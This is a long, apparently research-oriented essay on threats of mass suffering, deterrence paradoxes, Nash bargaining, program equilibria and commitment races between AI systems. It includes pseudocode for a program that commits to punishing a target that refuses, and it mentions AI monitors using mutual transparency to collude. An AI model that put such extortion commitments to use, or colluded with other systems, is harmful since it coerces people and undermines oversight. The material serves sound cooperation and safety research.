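Differences in w make the mutual-hostage relationship asymmetric. Two nuclear powers can each threaten what the other most wants to protect, but if a compassionate state faces an indifferent one, only the indifferent state can make an effective threat of suffering. The compassionate state would also lose more by carrying out such a threat, because it cares about the suffering it would cause. Baumann argues that extortion works well only if the threat hurts the target much more than the threatener. An indifferent actor easily meets that condition if inflicting the harm takes few resources and nobody retaliates.

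Retaliation doesn't have to inflict the same kind of harm as the original threat. In Baumann's example, Alice has a button that would destroy $10,000 of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Bob then acquires a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press his button if she presses hers, carrying out her threat would cost her $2,500 instead of $500, while she still stands to gain only $1,000. In the same way, a compassionate state could threaten an indifferent one's territory or computers. The target has to be something that the indifferent state values and the compassionate one can reach.

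The literature on s-risks builds a broader worry on this asymmetry. The Effective Altruism Foundation (2019), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, warns that failures of cooperation may be especially costly when threats are aimed at powerful agents that represent human values. Suppose an AI system cares only about making steel. Someone who wants to coerce it will threaten its steelworks, and if the threat fails, the world loses some steelworks. If the system cares about preventing suffering, the obvious threat is to cause suffering, and that is what happens if the threat fails. An altruistic agent could therefore bring about the outcome it most wants to avoid, simply by being known to care about it. (One proposed remedy is a surrogate goal, which would draw threats toward something harmless.)

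However, caring about victims doesn't necessarily make an actor easy to coerce. Giving in encourages others to make threats, and a compassionate actor has reason to worry about the victims of those later threats. Suppose the target would lose 10 now by yielding in the strait and another 60 through later extortion. Its b is then 70, and a threat of 50 fails even if the target fully believes it. Baumann gives this as a possible reason why many people feel strongly that one should never give in to extortion. A policy of never giving in removes the reason to make threats if threateners know about it and believe it, but it leads to more suffering until they do.

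Persuading more people to care about suffering creates more potential allies against a threatener, but it also makes suffering a more attractive thing to threaten. Baumann thinks the first effect may be a weak argument for moral advocacy, but doesn't claim to know which effect is larger. The Effective Altruism Foundation proposes looking for evidence in cases such as ransomware and hostage-taking, though it is unsure how much we could learn from them about powerful AI systems.

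### Victims who belong to neither side

In a nuclear standoff, the people under threat have a government that is a party to the dispute. The victims of a threatened atrocity could instead be people in an uninvolved country, animals or digital minds. They can't comply with the demand or retaliate, and their safety depends on how much the threatened actor cares about them.

In the earlier illustration, suppose the threatened suffering is 100. If targets give it full weight, 1 percent of them defy the threat and the expected suffering is 1. If they give it a tenth of full weight, H is 10, 37 percent defy, and the expected suffering is 37. Targets that were completely indifferent would all defy, but a threatener that knew this would have no reason to make the threat. Victims may therefore be in most danger when the target cares enough to attract a threat but not enough to give in to it. The danger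 is smaller if the threatener can judge the target's concern accurately, since it can then avoid threats that are likely to fail.

Such judgments would be especially difficult with digital minds. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the view that they could suffer as philosophically controversial. A target that cares fully about suffering, but sees only a one-in-ten chance that certain programs can feel, will treat a threat against them as a tenth as serious as the same threat against beings it knows can suffer. A threatener that overestimates the target's concern may make the threat, be defied and carry it out. Whether anyone then suffers depends on which theory of consciousness is true. The Cold War had no comparable problem, because no government doubted that the other side's citizens could die.

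Other actors may also care about the victims, which can help or hurt the actor being threatened. Baumann considers a version of Alice's button that would take $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob. If the ten agree to punish extortion together, Alice has less to gain from threatening any one of them and just as much to lose. If they don't, she can threaten them separately. When she threatens all ten at once, each hopes the others will pay, and anyone who pays may still be harmed because someone else refused. Governments that all care somewhat about the same victims would be similarly tempted to leave the concession to others.

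Victims that few people care about could still gain some protection from a general rule against extortion. Baumann distinguishes between objecting to what a threat would do and objecting to extortion itself. Many people who don't care about digital minds might still want to punish anyone who takes those minds hostage, because a different threat could target them next. Actors who don't know which side of a threat they will be on have an interest, on average, in such a rule. But each would rather leave enforcement to others, and an actor confident that it will always be the threatener has no reason to support the rule.

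### Suffering that can continue or stop

A threatener that inflicts suffering day by day, like one that destroys cities one at a time, can still threaten more harm after the target defies it. This may give it a reason to start the punishment that it would not have in an all-out nuclear exchange.

Suppose the target loses 2 and the threatener loses 1 for each day of suffering, and compliance would transfer something worth 10 from the target to the threatener. After ten days, the target has lost 20, twice what it would have lost by complying. But that loss is in the past, so the target should yield only if it expects more than five further days of harm. The threatener should continue for another day if there is more than a 10 percent chance that the target will yield that day. The longer the target holds out, the more stubborn it appears and the less reason the threatener has to continue, so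 a target that expects this will hold out longer.

If both sides know that the harm must end after 30 days, the threat fails. On day 30, yielding can't prevent any future suffering, so the target won't yield and the threatener gains nothing by inflicting harm. Since both know that nothing will happen on day 30, the threatener has no leverage on day 29 either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first. The bare nuclear threat has the same problem. Without a known final day, this reasoning has no starting point. It can then be rational for the threatener to punish until the target yields, and for the target to yield immediately. It can also be rational for the threatener never to begin, and game theory alone doesn't determine which will happen.

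The ability to stop the harm also affects the assurance that must accompany a threat. A threatener can reward compliance by visibly ending the harm, but it may be able to start again the following week, in which case the target would have gained only a pause. This keeps q, the chance of suffering despite complying, high and so weakens the threat.

Baumann points out that a threatener can show commitment by carrying out part of a threat. This doesn't work if it could carry out the threat only long after the conflict has ended, when it would also have little to gain by punishing anyone. Threats of suffering in the distant future should therefore be less believable than threats of immediate suffering, unless the threatener can bind itself in some other way.

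Like limited nuclear strikes, harm inflicted in installments is easier to begin than harm inflicted all at once, but it may leave time for a settlement or for others to intervene. Whether it would cause less suffering in total depends on how quickly one side gives up, and there is no direct evidence on how quickly that would happen.

### Whether a humane actor can make the threat

An actor that cares about suffering might still want to threaten it to prevent something terrible. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) examined the nuclear version of this problem by imagining a nation that could prevent a nuclear attack only by truly intending to retaliate, because its rival would probably discover a bluff. The nation knows that retaliation would be wrong, since it would kill millions of innocent people and might end the human race.

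Kavka called this a special deterrent situation. In such a situation, the defender correctly believes four things:

- It probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offense.
- This intention would very likely work.
- The threatened harm is very large, and is about as great as the harm of the offense or smaller.
- If the offense happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

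Kavka also assumed that when a great deal of harm and serious injustice are at stake, one should do what has the best expected consequences, as long as this involves at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He thought most people could accept this moral assumption.

It follows that the defender can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This conflicts with the common belief that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. If a man decides to kill his neighbor the next time the neighbor insults him, we condemn him even if no further insult comes. Kavka replied that a deterrent intention is unusual because the defender forms it to prevent the situation in which the defender would carry it out. The intention also affects the rival's behavior whether or not the defender retaliates.

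A second paradox is that a good and rational defender can't form the intention to carry out the threat, because it can't sincerely plan to do something it knows it will have conclusive reasons not to do, even by an effort of will. Kavka described such a person as "a captive in the prison of his own virtue".

The defender might escape this problem by deliberately making itself vengeful, and Kavka's third paradox is that corrupting itself in this way could be the right thing to do. It could also hand control to people eager to punish, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. A nation that is already vengeful might even do wrong by reforming itself. Kavka compared three men in this position. One refuses to corrupt himself, another succeeds in doing so, and a third tries sincerely but fails. Kavka thought we would admire the third man most, although he is the only one who doesn't do what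 he set out to do.

These arguments would justify very few threats of mass suffering. If the strait is worth 10 and the threatened harm is 10,000, the harm far exceeds the offense, and the situation isn't the kind Kavka describes. A humane government could appeal to his argument only if it were trying to prevent an atrocity on a similar scale.

Some critics deny that the intention could be right. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) counts the philosopher Anthony Kenny among those who hold that threatening to use nuclear weapons is wrong because using them would be. Criminal law raises a similar question. Finkelstein and Katz point out in *Contrived Defenses* that people normally may not use deadly force merely to protect property, but may sometimes be allowed to threaten to use it.

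By contrast, the philosopher David Gauthier defended retaliation itself. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) explains that Gauthier thought an intention to retaliate is rational if it serves the agent's aims, and inferred that acting on it is rational too. If he is right, a rational defender could sincerely threaten retaliation, though retaliating might still be immoral.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, withdrew this defense after comparing threats with promises. Suppose a farmer gets help with his harvest by promising to help his neighbor later. Keeping the promise takes work, but he still ends up better off than if he had never made it. When a threat fails, carrying it out leaves the threatener worse off than if it had never made the threat. Gauthier concluded that a rational agent can't sincerely make an isolated threat of this kind. A general policy of making threats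 can still be rational. If the policy has brought an agent benefits worth 50, it can lose 5 by punishing one act of defiance and still be ahead.

No deterrent policy could justify what Gauthier called an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the threatener if carried out, because the disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained. This limits any actor that would suffer badly from carrying out its threat, including a compassionate one that counts the victims' suffering as its own loss, but not an indifferent actor that can inflict suffering safely and with few resources.

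In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, David Lewis (1984) agreed with Kavka that it could be right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to carry it out. He saw no contradiction, because these are two different acts. He considered an officer who is ready to commit a useless massacre to protect his country a mixture of good and evil, and thought we don't need to reach a single verdict on him.

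But Lewis denied that actual nuclear deterrence was paradoxical. After an attack, a president would know very little about what had happened and couldn't be sure that retaliation was useless. It might destroy unfired missiles or stop the war. A government could therefore intend to retaliate only when and as far as it would be right, and Lewis thought this would be enough to deter any enemy. His solution is harder to apply to suffering. Attacking a missile silo might save a city, but making hostages suffer doesn't disarm anyone, so a humane actor could rarely believe that the punishment might serve a defensive purpose.

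The victims' innocence makes such threats harder to justify. Lewis objected that massive retaliation against the Soviet Union would fall mainly on people the regime already oppressed. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, defends some deterrent violence as self-defense, but his principle concerns wrongdoers whose own conduct forces others to choose between harming them and being harmed, so it does not support harming bystanders.

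McMahan (1985) argued in *Deterrence and Deontology* that the whole debate put too much weight on intentions. He imagined two countries that face the same hostile nuclear power. The leaders of Sinceria intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia have moral doubts and deliberately leave open whether they would retaliate. Their enemy senses this and is more likely to attack them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Sinceria has a 1 percent chance of being attacked and a 90 percent chance of retaliating if it is. Its overall chance of using nuclear weapons is 0.9 percent. If Incertia has a 10 percent chance of being attacked and a 30 percent chance of retaliating, its overall chance is 3 percent. Incertia has the better intentions but is more than three times as likely to commit the massacre. McMahan concluded that the main wrong is risking the massacre. By this standard, a threat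 of mass suffering becomes harder to justify as the harm grows, unless the chance of carrying it out shrinks to match.

He also doubted that a democracy could rely on a bluff. Even if the president secretly planned never to fire, the officers down the chain of command would have to be willing to fire. A state that gave the task to an AI system might not need willing officers, but it would be building Kavka's retaliation machine and would still be responsible for the risk.

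### Reasons to doubt that such threats would work

One objection is that nobody would believe an extreme threat. In the illustration, suppose the target's estimate of p falls as H rises, so that p = 10/H. Then p × H is always 10, and 37 percent of targets defy the threat whether H is 100 or 10,000, so the larger threat gains the threatener nothing. If the threatener does punish every act of defiance, the expected harm at H = 10,000 is about 3,700. Disbelief removes most of the reason to make extreme threats, but it makes the consequences much worse if someone sincerely makes one anyway.

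Leaders doubted all-out nuclear threats because carrying them out would have been suicidal. An actor that is indifferent to the victims and safe from retaliation has no such reason to hold back, so the probability that the target thinks it will follow through (p) may fall only slightly as the threatened harm (H) grows. The drop is larger if the threatener cares about the victims or if others can punish it.

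Extreme threats could also provoke a first strike. Under the earlier rule, a state strikes when the chance of an enemy attack exceeds f/s, the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first. Suppose a compassionate state would count the threatened suffering as a loss of 10,000, and could prevent it by striking first at a loss of 50. It would strike if it thought the enemy had more than a 0.5 percent chance of carrying out the threat. If the enemy could still inflict most of the suffering after being hit, so that f was 9,000, the threshold would rise to 90 percent. The usual nuclear advice to protect the means of retaliation therefore still applies, but the uncomfortable result is that stability would depend on protecting the means of causing suffering.

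The pressure to strike first would fall mainly on the more humane side, since an indifferent state has no reason to prevent suffering for its own sake. Baumann expects potential targets to start protecting themselves long before anyone threatens them, for instance by acquiring strong counterthreats. These preparations could themselves cause trouble, because others may be unable to tell them from plans for extortion.

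The most persuasive objection is that threats of ordinary losses would coerce just as well as threats of suffering. Lewis noted that the small American arsenal of the late 1940s had seemed enough to deter Stalin. In the illustration, a threatened loss of 100 deters almost everyone whom any threat could deter, and that loss could be money, ships or territory. An actor that threatened worse would gain almost nothing, and might lose trading partners and turn more of the world against it.

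The objection is weaker if the threatener has little credibility. Suppose there is only a 1 percent chance that it will punish defiance, and the targets know this. If it threatens a harm of 100, a target that defies it expects a harm of 1, and about 91 percent defy. If it threatens 10,000, a target that defies it expects 100, and only 1 percent defy. The expected harm averaged over all targets is about 1 in both cases, but the larger threat gets far more compliance. A threatener with little credibility could therefore have a reason to threaten mass suffering when a more credible one wouldn't, especially if it couldn't harm anything else that the target valued.

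## Game theory of binding commitments between AI systems

In the strait example, the target could never be sure that the threatener would follow through. Suppose instead that both sides are AI systems that can bind themselves completely, and that each can see when the other has done so. The credibility of a threat, p, is then 1. Game theorists began analysing binding threats in the 1950s. That work and the newer work on AI are theoretical, and most of both deals with threats in general rather than threats of suffering.

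### How a threat changes the settlement

John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) models bargaining between two players in two stages. First, each player announces a binding threat. Then, knowing both threats, each demands a share of what they could gain by agreeing. If both demands can be met, the players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both must carry out their threats.

Suppose agreement is worth 10 and the players can pay each other freely. Write d₁ and d₂ for their no-deal payoffs, meaning what each would have after both threats. Nash's solution then gives

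player 1: (10 + d₁ − d₂) / 2, and player 2: (10 + d₂ − d₁) / 2.

If neither player can hurt the other, both no-deal payoffs are 0 and each player gets 5. If player 1 can threaten an action that would lower its own payoff by 1 and player 2's by 7, the no-deal payoffs become −1 and −7. Agreeing then raises their combined payoff from −8 to 10, a gain of 18, which they split equally. Player 1 gets −1 + 9 = 8 and player 2 gets −7 + 9 = 2. The threat shifts 3 from player 2 to player 1, even though both know in advance that it will not be carried out.

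Only the difference between the no-deal payoffs affects the split. A threat that would make each player lose 100 therefore changes nothing, but one that would make player 1 lose 1 and player 2 lose 100 entitles player 1 to 54.5. Player 2 then has to hand over the whole 10 and another 44.5 from its own resources. An indifferent threatener facing a compassionate target is in roughly player 1's position. *Cooperative Strategic Games*, by Kohlberg and Neyman, extends the idea to any number of players. In its solution, the ability to inflict losses on others raises the value of a player's position, after subtracting what the player would lose by inflicting them.

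Player 2 can improve its share with a counterthreat. If it can threaten to lower player 1's no-deal payoff by another 6 while lowering its own by another 2, the no-deal payoffs become −7 and −9, and the split returns to 6 and 4. But a breakdown would now leave the pair with a combined loss of 16 instead of 8. The weaker player may also do worse by bargaining than it would in a game without binding threats. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that Nash's settlement can give a player less than it would get in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

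Nash's rule picks one of many possible settlements. With no-deal payoffs of −1 and −7, demands of 9 and 1 are compatible, as are demands of 6 and 4, and in either case neither player could gain by asking for something else. *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) describes how Nash smoothed the boundary between compatible and incompatible demands, then studied what happened to the equilibrium as he reduced the smoothing. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) gave the result a firmer basis, and *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) showed that several rival theories lead to the same split when players can make side payments. Still, nothing forces actual bargainers to follow the rule, and if one demands 8 and the other demands 5, both carry out their threats.

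### Programs that read each other

Nash assumed that threats are binding. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how software could make them binding. In a program game, each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

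Tennenholtz's main example is the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so two ordinary players end up with 1 each. Now let both submit this program:

```
IF the other program is identical to this one
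    cooperate
ELSE
    defect
```

The texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player that submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1.

The same device can support extortion. In the next game, a threatener wants a concession worth 6. Punishing the target would reduce the target's payoff by 50 and the threatener's by 1. Each cell lists the target's payoff first.

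| | Threatener leaves the target alone | Threatener punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Target refuses | 0, 0 | −50, −1 |
| Target concedes | −6, +6 | −56, +5 |

If the players choose their actions directly and simultaneously, the threatener never punishes, because punishing costs it 1 whatever the target does. The target therefore refuses. In a program game, the threatener can submit this instead:

```
IF the target's program is "concede"
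    leave the target alone
ELSE
    punish
```

If the threatener submits the program that punishes refusal, the target's best response is "concede", because it then loses 6 instead of 50. The threatener gets 6 and can't do better with any other program, so this is a program equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the target submits "refuse" and the threatener submits "leave the target alone". A threatener that switched to the punishing program would then lose 1 and gain nothing. The theory doesn't predict which equilibrium will occur.

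Tennenholtz proved a general version of this result. A program equilibrium can produce any outcome that the players' strategies could produce, as long as each player gets at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the most it could get if everyone else were trying to hold it down. If the threatener can inflict a harsher punishment, the target's threat point is lower, so deals that are worse for the target can be stable. For example, if the threatener could inflict a loss of 5,000 instead of 50, a program equilibrium could impose almost any loss up to 5,000 on the target, provided the threatener could make a demand that large.

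Programs that compare text are brittle. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that two people who write slightly different versions of the cooperating program will defect against each other. In the extortion game, a target that concedes but words its program differently is still punished and loses 56.

More robust programs respond to what the other program does. One type cooperates if it can prove that the other will, though proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible. Another type cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two programs of this second type play each other, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates outright and the rest copy it. A program that always defects against this type gets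 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, which is less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating. Cooper and colleagues extended the method to games with more players, but proved that simulation can't support all of Tennenholtz's equilibria unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

Even specialists find it hard to predict how such programs will act toward each other. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that some designs that look certain to defect against each other in fact cooperate. Real systems will usually know only part of each other's workings. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other. The paper treats this as a danger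 as well as a benefit, because AI systems meant to check one another could use the same knowledge to collude.

### Why a threatener would still punish

In Nash's model and in both equilibria of the extortion game, nobody punishes anyone because all the players know everything relevant. Punishment can occur when the threatener doesn't know how much the target cares about the threatened suffering. Suppose the threatener thinks the target is equally likely to count the suffering as a loss of 4 or of 12, and punishing would reduce the threatener's own payoff by 1. A demand just under 4 always succeeds. A demand just under 12 succeeds half the time and yields about 5.5 on average, after subtracting the loss from punishing. The threatener therefore makes the larger demand and has to punish half the time. The larger demand remains its best choice as long as it puts the chance that the target would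 lose 12 above about 38 percent.

A target that cares less about the threatened suffering has reason to tell the threatener so, but so does one that is only pretending to, so the threatener has no reason to believe the claim without proof. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher on conflict between AI systems, makes the general point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that even if both sides regret a conflict, the choices leading to it weren't necessarily bad bets given what each side knew.

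Errors in predicting the target's response have a similar effect, but they matter less to a threatener that loses little by punishing, such as one that doesn't care about the victims. In the extortion game, the threatener gains 6 from each concession and loses 1 from each punishment, so it breaks even if only one target in seven gives in. If it lost 100 from each punishment, as it might with a threat that would ruin it, it would need to be about 94 percent sure that the target would yield.

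The two sides may also bind themselves to incompatible demands. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a hypothetical case in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

### When both sides commit

Game theorists call this kind of conflict Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 10. Each can either stay flexible or commit to demanding 8 and carrying out its threat if refused.

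| | B stays flexible | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| A commits | 8, 2 | −25, −25 |

If A sees that B has committed, it should accept 2. Suppose instead that A has to choose without knowing whether B has committed, and puts the probability at c. Committing is then worth 8 − 33c to A on average, and staying flexible is worth 5 − 3c. A should therefore commit if c is below 10 percent.

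If each side commits exactly 10 percent of the time and both know it, they clash 1 percent of the time. But if each puts the chance that the other has committed at only 5 percent, both will reasonably commit, and each will lose 25. If each would lose 2,500 in a clash instead, a side needs to be much more confident before it commits, because it should do so only if it puts that chance below about 0.12 percent. A side that was wrongly confident would then cause a hundred times as much damage.

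The table also shows why neither side wants to wait, since the side that commits first gets 8 and the side that finds out gets 2. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this can draw agents into a race. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how the available options came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to stop them. Such an agent wants to commit before it learns what others have committed to, since it would adapt to whatever it learned. So it may commit before it has thought carefully. An agent can commit years after its rival and still count as first if it didn't know about the rival's commitment.

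An AI system could instead promise to withdraw its demand if it clashes with the other side's. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that this may not help, because a rival that knows about the promise can make a high demand and wait for the first system to back down. Each system therefore has a reason to keep its own demand unconditional.

Agents that only want to be fair can get into the same trouble. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying, but one defines fairness by Nash's bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose they are dividing 10 units, the first can use no more than 5, and each gets nothing without a deal. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, or about 3.3 for the first system and 6.7 for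 the second. If the first insists on 5 and the second on 6.7, their demands total 11.7 units. Each sees the other as a bully, and in Kokotajlo's story they end up in all-out war.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, proposed a way for such agents to compromise. Each starts with the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for each side, then lists others that are worse for both and reduce its own payoff slightly more than the other's, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other. They settle on an outcome that appears on both lists. Neither gains by exaggerating what it considers fair, and both lose a little but avoid a war. DiGiovanni accepts that this works if both sides take part. But one side may refuse because it expects the other, no longer fearing an all-out conflict, to demand more.

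It is unclear how likely commitment races are. Brutal threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people today, and Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome for AI systems. He worries that they could bind themselves more easily than people can, by changing their code, and might be harder to retaliate against. In 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent system could avoid the problem by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. He or she now defends only the narrower claim that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster. DiGiovanni expects capable agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more counterparts will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one, but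 thinks many people are too confident about this.

### Refusing every threat

In the extortion game, a policy of never giving in fully protects the target if the threatener reads the target's program, "refuse", before choosing its own, because the threatener then gains nothing from a threat. The policy fails if the threatener is already committed, can't read the target's program or doesn't believe what it reads. It also fails if the threatener wants to cause the harm anyway, or wants to impress other targets by punishing this one. In all these cases the target loses the full 50. It would have lost only 6 by conceding, unless the threatener was going to cause the harm anyway.

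Let k be the chance of meeting a threatener that will punish refusal whatever the target's policy. A target that always refuses loses 50k on average. One that always gives in loses 6 each time, assuming that every threatener takes advantage of it. Refusing is better if k is below 12 percent. If the threatened loss were 5,000, k would have to be below 0.12 percent. A policy that makes good sense against ordinary blackmail may therefore be reckless against a threat of mass suffering, unless the target is almost certain that threateners will respond to it. (Counting the later threats that a concession would invite makes refusal look better.)

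A target could also give in only some of the time. Suppose the fair division of 10 is 5 each and the other side demands 8. If the target accepts with a probability of just under 62.5 percent, and a refusal leaves the other side with nothing, the other side gets slightly less than 5 on average and would have done better to ask for half. The target refuses larger demands more often, so demanding more than a fair share never increases the other side's average gain.

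DiGiovanni calls a policy like this the Fair Policy, and objects that it prevents conflict only if nearly everyone adopts it or the other side chooses its demand in response to it. But the target deliberately did not base its policy on the other side's demand, to avoid being exploited, and the other side may have reasoned the same way. If the other side has already locked in a demand for 8, the policy leads to conflict more than a third of the time.

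### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

To refuse only threats, an AI system needs a way to identify them. Nash's formula doesn't provide one. If player 2 would be left with −7 without a deal, the formula gives the same result whether player 1 would inflict that loss or merely stop providing something player 2 depends on.

Whether a demand counts as a threat or an offer can depend on the baseline it is compared with. One baseline that seems natural is what would have happened if the other party didn't exist. By that standard, "pay me or I'll sink your ships" is a threat, while "pay me or I won't sell you fuel" is an offer. Now suppose one state has kept a strait clear of pirates for fifty years and wants to be paid for it. Its neighbor, which built its ports on the assumption that the patrols would continue, may well see the demand as extortion. Each side has chosen a reasonable baseline,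 and each could conclude that the other is making threats.

Another test for a threat is whether a party would act against its own interest purely to influence the other. The punishing program meets this test because it loses 1 by inflicting harm that gains it nothing. But so does a seller who turns down a low but profitable offer in the hope of a better one later. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives this as an example of a commitment whose merits aren't obvious. Refusing to give in to extortion also counts as a threat under this test, because the target accepts a loss of 50 rather than give up 6. If both sides refuse threats but identify them by different tests, their refusals can cause the conflict they were meant to prevent.

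### Whether to give in to a threat already made

Suppose the policy has failed and a binding threat is in place. The target can pay 6 or lose 50, and its choice now can't change whether it was threatened. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only the effects of its choice, so the target should pay.

The opposing argument is that the threatener made the threat because it predicted this reasoning. An agent could instead be what decision theorists call updateless, meaning that it follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned of the threat. Such an agent would refuse even after being threatened, and a threatener that could predict this would probably not have made the threat. On this view, the loss of 50 is worth accepting because the same policy prevents most threats from being made.

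DiGiovanni doubts that an agent needs an unusual decision theory to deter threats by refusing to give in to them. An agent that follows causal decision theory can foresee that refusing would discourage threats, and can submit a program that refuses before anyone threatens it. A potential threatener reads the program and makes no threat, so the deterrence works through ordinary cause and effect. An unusual decision theory would recommend a different choice mainly when the agent had no chance to commit beforehand.

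Updatelessness also stops helping the target if the threatener is updateless too. The threatener can resolve to make its threat regardless of what it learns about the target, for the same reason that the target resolves to refuse regardless of what it learns about the threat. Each ignores information that would weaken its position, so they are back in the game of Chicken, choosing without knowledge of each other. They may also start from different guesses about how likely the other is to back down. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a reason to do it early, before they understand the consequences.

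Gauthier's argument that a rational agent can't sincerely make an isolated threat seems to apply to isolated refusals as well. If a commitment to refuse fails to prevent a threat, a target that then refuses ends up worse off than if it had never made the commitment. A general policy of refusal can still be rational if it sometimes fails, but only if it has prevented enough other threats to make up for the failures. A target that faces only one enormous threat may have no such gains to offset the loss.

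A different argument for restraint applies to AI systems that closely resemble each other. Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose that in the Chicken table, A assigns probability r to B making the same choice as A. Committing then has an expected payoff of 8 − 33r and staying flexible has one of 2 + 3r, so A should stay flexible if r is above one in six. Two copies of the same model could easily exceed that threshold. DiGiovanni is skeptical that independently built systems would. They might accept the same decision theory but still differ in how they model the situation and in which evidence about the other side they consider important.

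### Commitment as a dual-use ability

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes the ability to make credible commitments as dual-use, since it serves threats as well as promises. An AI system that reliably erased private information after using it would be easier to trust than a person, who can't forget on purpose. But ransomware would become more effective if attackers could guarantee that they would restore a victim's files after payment. This promise makes the extortion work by giving the victim the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needed.

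Commitments can also go wrong when nobody intends any harm. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override it, but trusted the system. The report suggests keeping people in control of the most dangerous decisions, but this case shows that their presence may not be enough. There is also pressure to remove human control, because some threats are believable only if no human can stop them. In a network of AI agents, a small mistake could spread if one agent's punishment triggered the commitments of others.

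The report also recommends research on AI systems that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change. Renegotiation would have helped both sides in the Chicken game after they clashed. However, a rival may exploit a system that it knows will renegotiate, which is the problem the Center on Long-Term Risk raised about revocable demands. The Center would prioritize commitments that help cooperation over those that help coercion. Its agenda concentrates on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off.

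Some trust can develop without binding commitments. If AI agents had permanent identifiers, others could check how they had behaved in the past and refuse to deal with those that broke their word. An agent could use the same system to build a reputation for carrying out threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* considers this less of a danger, because the agent would have to accept losses to punish people and then escape punishment itself. Those obstacles would do little to stop a powerful actor that could inflict suffering with little loss to itself and had no reason to fear retaliation.

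## Verification: what each side must be able to check

Players in a program game can read each other's programs perfectly. Real adversaries rely on satellites, inspectors and spies, and have reasons to hide things. In the strait, four facts matter:

- The threatener is able to inflict the suffering.
- It is bound to do so if the fleet sails.
- The fleet has stayed in port.
- The suffering has stopped, or never began.

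The threatener has to check on the fleet, and the target has to check everything else. Arms control experts and AI researchers have studied how to check similar facts, though not with threats of suffering in mind.

Doubt about the threatener's ability or commitment lowers p. If the target thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the threatener can cause the harm, and a 15 percent chance that it is committed to doing so if it can, p is 7.5 percent. With b = 10 and H = 100, the expected harm is 7.5, which is less than b, so the target sends the fleet. A secret commitment is worse than none, because the harm follows even though the target wasn't deterred. If the threatener has installed a program that is certain to carry out the punishment, but the target puts the chance of this at 5 percent, the target sends the fleet and suffers the full harm, and the threatener gains nothing.

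Mistakes about compliance affect both p and q. Suppose the threatener punishes whenever its sensors report that the fleet has sailed. Then p is how often they detect a real sailing, and q is how often they raise a false alarm. With rates of 90 and 5 percent, (p − q) × H is 85 and the target complies. If the sensors raise the alarm equally often whether or not the fleet has sailed, the target gains nothing by complying. A threat of 10,000 would deter even with poor sensors, but with a 5 percent false alarm rate an obedient target would lose 500 on average, in a dispute worth 10. The target therefore has an interest in helping the threatener monitor the fleet accurately.

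If the target can't tell whether the suffering has stopped, it has to assume that the harm may continue no matter what the target does. This also raises q.

### Whether the threatener can do the harm

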